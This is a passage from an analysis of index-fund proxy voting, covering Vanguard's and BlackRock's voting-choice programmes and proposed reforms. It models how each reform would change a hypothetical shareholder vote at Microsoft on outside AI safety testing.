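Vanguard's voting-choice programme grew from 82,000 participants in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026, and Vanguard opened it to many more funds, including its S&P 500 fund (Vanguard, 2026). Nearly 22 million investors can now choose, and just over 2% have done so. In 2025 the eligible funds held $264 billion, and about 3.4% of that money took part (Vanguard, 2025). The proportion of money taking part was almost the same in 2026.

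BlackRock's rate is higher because its programme is mainly for institutions, such as pension funds, which have staff to make the choice. The $923 billion is only about a tenth of the $8.79 trillion it manages in index shares. Some institutions can write their own voting policy, and those with separate accounts can vote on particular topics or companies. A pension fund that cares about AI safety can therefore already vote its part of BlackRock's Microsoft shares for a proposal on it.

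Vanguard's savers have to choose a single policy that covers every vote at every company. The table shows their choices, weighted by the money in their funds. The last column shows how each policy would vote on an AI safety proposal that the board opposes, as inferred from the descriptions in Vanguard's *Investor Choice*.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Likely vote on an AI safety proposal |
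|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% | Against |
| Egan-Jones "wealth-focused" policy | – | – | 23% | 22% | Against, unless it would directly help to generate revenue |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% | Probably against |
| Glass Lewis ESG policy | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% | Probably in favour if it asks for a report |
| Copy other shareholders' votes | – | – | 1% | 1% | Divided as the others are |
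| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | – | – | None |

A dash means that Vanguard did not offer the policy that year. Egan-Jones is a smaller rival of ISS and Glass Lewis. The entry for the fund's own policy is based on the record of Vanguard, which supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026).

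In 2026, 88% of the money went to policies that would probably oppose an AI safety proposal. The fall in support for the ESG policy isn't a reliable measure of changing opinion, because investors in the newly added funds may differ from those in the 2023 pilot.

Employers make some of the choices for savers. Nearly 80 employers that sponsor retirement plans take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of more than a million workers.

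The programmes will keep growing. Vanguard plans to extend its programme to all its US share index funds in 2027, and to eight funds for professional investors in Europe, according to Investment International's *Vanguard adds Ireland-domiciled funds to shareholder voting programme*. Its settlement of the coal suit requires it to offer voting choice until at least June 2032 in funds that hold half of its US share assets, according to CIO's *Vanguard Settles States’ Coal Stock Manipulation Complaint for $29.5M*. Vanguard had announced the largest part of this expansion four months before it settled.

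### What savers want

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of index-fund savers how they want their shares voted on AI safety. The closest is the PensionBee survey on an AI committee at Amazon, which covered only one provider's customers.

Among savers who hold their funds directly with Vanguard and chose a voting policy, 38% of those under 30 picked the Glass Lewis ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Younger savers would therefore probably give a shareholder proposal on AI more support, but they usually have less money in their funds and so have fewer votes.

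Most savers make no choice, and it is hard to know why. Some may trust the manager, and others may not know about the programme or care how the shares are voted. Vanguard's surveys have found strong interest in voting choice, but few eligible savers have used it.

### How the reforms would change a close AI vote

Suppose Microsoft's shareholders vote on a proposal for outside safety tests of new AI models. The Big Three cast 26% of the votes, as in the earlier calculation, and other shareholders cast 74%. The table shows the proposal's total support when 45% or 55% of the other votes favour it. "Against" and "for" describe how the Big Three would vote under their own policies.

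| Rule for the Big Three's shares | 45% of others in favour; managers against | 45% of others in favour; managers for | 55% of others in favour; managers against | 55% of others in favour; managers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers vote them, as now | 33% | 59% | 41% | 67% |
| Every saver picks a policy, in the proportions at Vanguard in 2026 | 37% | 44% | 44% | 51% |
| Funds don't vote, or copy other shareholders | 45% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
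| Each manager may own no more than 1% of Microsoft | 43% | 47% | 53% | 57% |

If 45% of the other voters favour the proposal, it passes only under the present system, and only if the managers support it. If 55% favour it, the managers can block it now, but they couldn't if their funds stopped voting or had to sell most of their shares.

Splitting the voting teams changes much less. If only Vanguard's larger team supported the proposal and support elsewhere were 45%, total support would be about 43%. If BlackRock's index team also supported it, the total would be about 51%, so two teams' votes could still be enough to pass the proposal.

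### Passing votes through to savers

Voting choice seems a natural answer to Coates because it returns the decision to the people whose money is at stake, but it may not help AI safety, as the table's scenarios show. If every saver chose as Vanguard's participants did in 2026, a proposal with 45% support among other shareholders would fail even if the Big Three backed it. If savers chose as participants did in the 2023 pilot, when 45% of the money went to the ESG policy, the same proposal would pass with 54% if the Big Three backed it and fail with 45% if they opposed it.

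*Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models when passing votes through to savers makes them better off. Passing votes through tends to help when savers know something about a proposal that the manager doesn't. It can harm them when they differ only in what they want, because too many may keep their votes rather than leave them to the manager, making the outcome less informed.

Suppose a fund's savers are evenly divided between people who always want more caution about AI and people who always want less. If they all vote, they cancel each other out, even on a proposal where the evidence is clear. A manager that studied the proposal might have made a choice both groups would accept. But neither group wants to be the first to give its votes back to the manager, because the other group would then outvote it.

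AI probably fits the harmful case better, because most disagreements among savers are likely to be about how much risk to accept, even though a few savers are AI researchers who know more than any voting team. The argument for delegating also assumes that the manager studies each proposal, and Vanguard's record of supporting no environmental or social proposals gives little sign that it does so on those matters.

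Crozier and colleagues describe informal proposals from some politicians and campaigners to make index funds vote all their shares in proportion to the instructions they receive from investors. If Vanguard had to do this now, the investors behind 3.8% of the eligible money would decide the votes for all of it.

Companies have begun to collect savers' votes themselves. Since 2026, ExxonMobil has let individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with its board. By March, more than 100,000 people who together held over 3% of the shares had signed up, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* (Westcott, 2026). If people who hold 3% of Microsoft's shares and don't usually vote signed up for a similar program, the 59% result in the table would fall to 57%.

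### Making index funds abstain or copy other votes

Dorothy Lund, a law professor, argued in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018) that lawmakers should consider stopping index funds from voting. She thinks their managers have little reason to become well informed, so their votes dilute those of active investors who have studied the company. Mirror voting, in which a fund copies the votes of other shareholders, has nearly the same effect on the result as not voting.

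Under either rule, a proposal at Microsoft would need half of the votes cast by shareholders other than the Big Three. It now needs 68% of those votes if the Big Three oppose it and 32% if they support it. Because the Big Three usually oppose AI proposals, either rule would raise the recorded support for most of these proposals.

Supporters of AI proposals would get some vote results that embarrass boards, but they would lose the chance to persuade the fund managers. Which matters more depends on whether the Big Three might change their minds. They might, since all three supported far more environmental and social proposals in 2021 than they do now.

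If index funds didn't vote, founders would also gain power. At Amazon, insiders' share of the votes would grow from 11% to 14%, and a proposal they opposed would need 58% of all other votes to pass. The rule would have to require funds not to vote at all, rather than formally abstain, because some companies count an abstention as a vote against. Without the Big Three, turnout at Microsoft would fall from 80% to about 59%, still above the half of shares usually needed for a valid meeting.

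Savers have shown little interest in mirror voting, choosing it for only 1% of the money in Vanguard's programme in 2026. But regulators have become more open to managers voting less. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (January 2026), Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, criticised the industry's habit of voting on everything and urged managers to reconsider it. He spoke in an official capacity, though his views don't bind the SEC. A manager that took his advice and stopped voting on shareholder proposals would carry out part of Lund's reform without any new law.

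### Capping what one manager can own

*A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl, 2017) recommends a limit on common ownership. In an industry with only a few large companies, an investor with stakes in more than one of them could own no more than 1% of the industry. Index funds would be exempt if they copied other shareholders' votes and didn't talk to companies.

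If regulators treated cloud computing as such an industry, each of the Big Three could keep a large stake in one company, cut its stakes in all of them, or become passive. Most index funds would choose to be passive, because they have to hold the companies in their index. The Microsoft vote would then have the same result as under Lund's rule.

The table's last row shows what would happen if the managers sold down to about 1% of Microsoft and the buyers voted like other shareholders. The managers could then change the result only if the other voters were almost evenly divided.

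The companies' incentives would change most if each fund manager kept a large stake in only one of them. If Vanguard kept only Microsoft and BlackRock kept only Amazon, each would want its company to win customers from the other's. Posner and his coauthors want stronger competition because it would lower prices, but in AI it could also speed up the race between companies. Vanguard's vote at Microsoft might even carry more weight than it does now, if it bought some of the shares that BlackRock and State Street had to sell.

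### Bills in Congress

The most direct attempt to legislate on index-fund voting was the INDEX Act, which Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska introduced in 2022. It would have required managers of index funds holding more than 1% of a company to vote according to their investors' instructions. The bill did not become law. If it had, and savers had responded at the present rate, the Big Three would have lost nearly all their votes on contested questions. The proposal in the example would have received about 45%, the same as under abstention.

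Recent bills mostly concern proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Crozier and colleagues list three that members of Congress had introduced by mid-2026:

- The Protecting Americans' Retirement Savings from Politics Act would make advisers register with the SEC and put economic factors first unless a client asks otherwise. It would also limit automatic voting on their recommendations.
- The Stopping Proxy Advisor Racketeering Act would bar an adviser from making recommendations where it has certain conflicts of interest, such as consulting for the company.
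- The Corporate Governance Fairness Act, a Senate bill, would require registration and regular SEC examinations for conflicts.

None of the three had become law at that point. A separate House-passed bill would make it harder for people who manage others' investments to consider ESG factors, but CIO judged the Senate unlikely to pass it. Bills that don't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

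The proxy-adviser bills would affect only the 74% of votes that the Big Three don't cast. If the bills reduced other shareholders' support for the safety proposal from 45% to 40%, total support would fall by 3.7 points. The proposal would still pass with about 56% if the Big Three voted for it. The bills would therefore make proposals depend on the Big Three's votes more often.

Some fund managers are changing how they vote without waiting for Congress. Westcott reports that the fund arms of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo have stopped using the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. JPMorgan is moving to its own system, Proxy IQ, which uses AI to analyse companies' proposals and inform its votes. Glass Lewis will drop its standard voting policy in 2027 and help clients write their own. A campaign for an AI safety proposal may then have to persuade many investors separately, whereas it could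 once win a large group of votes through a single adviser's recommendation.
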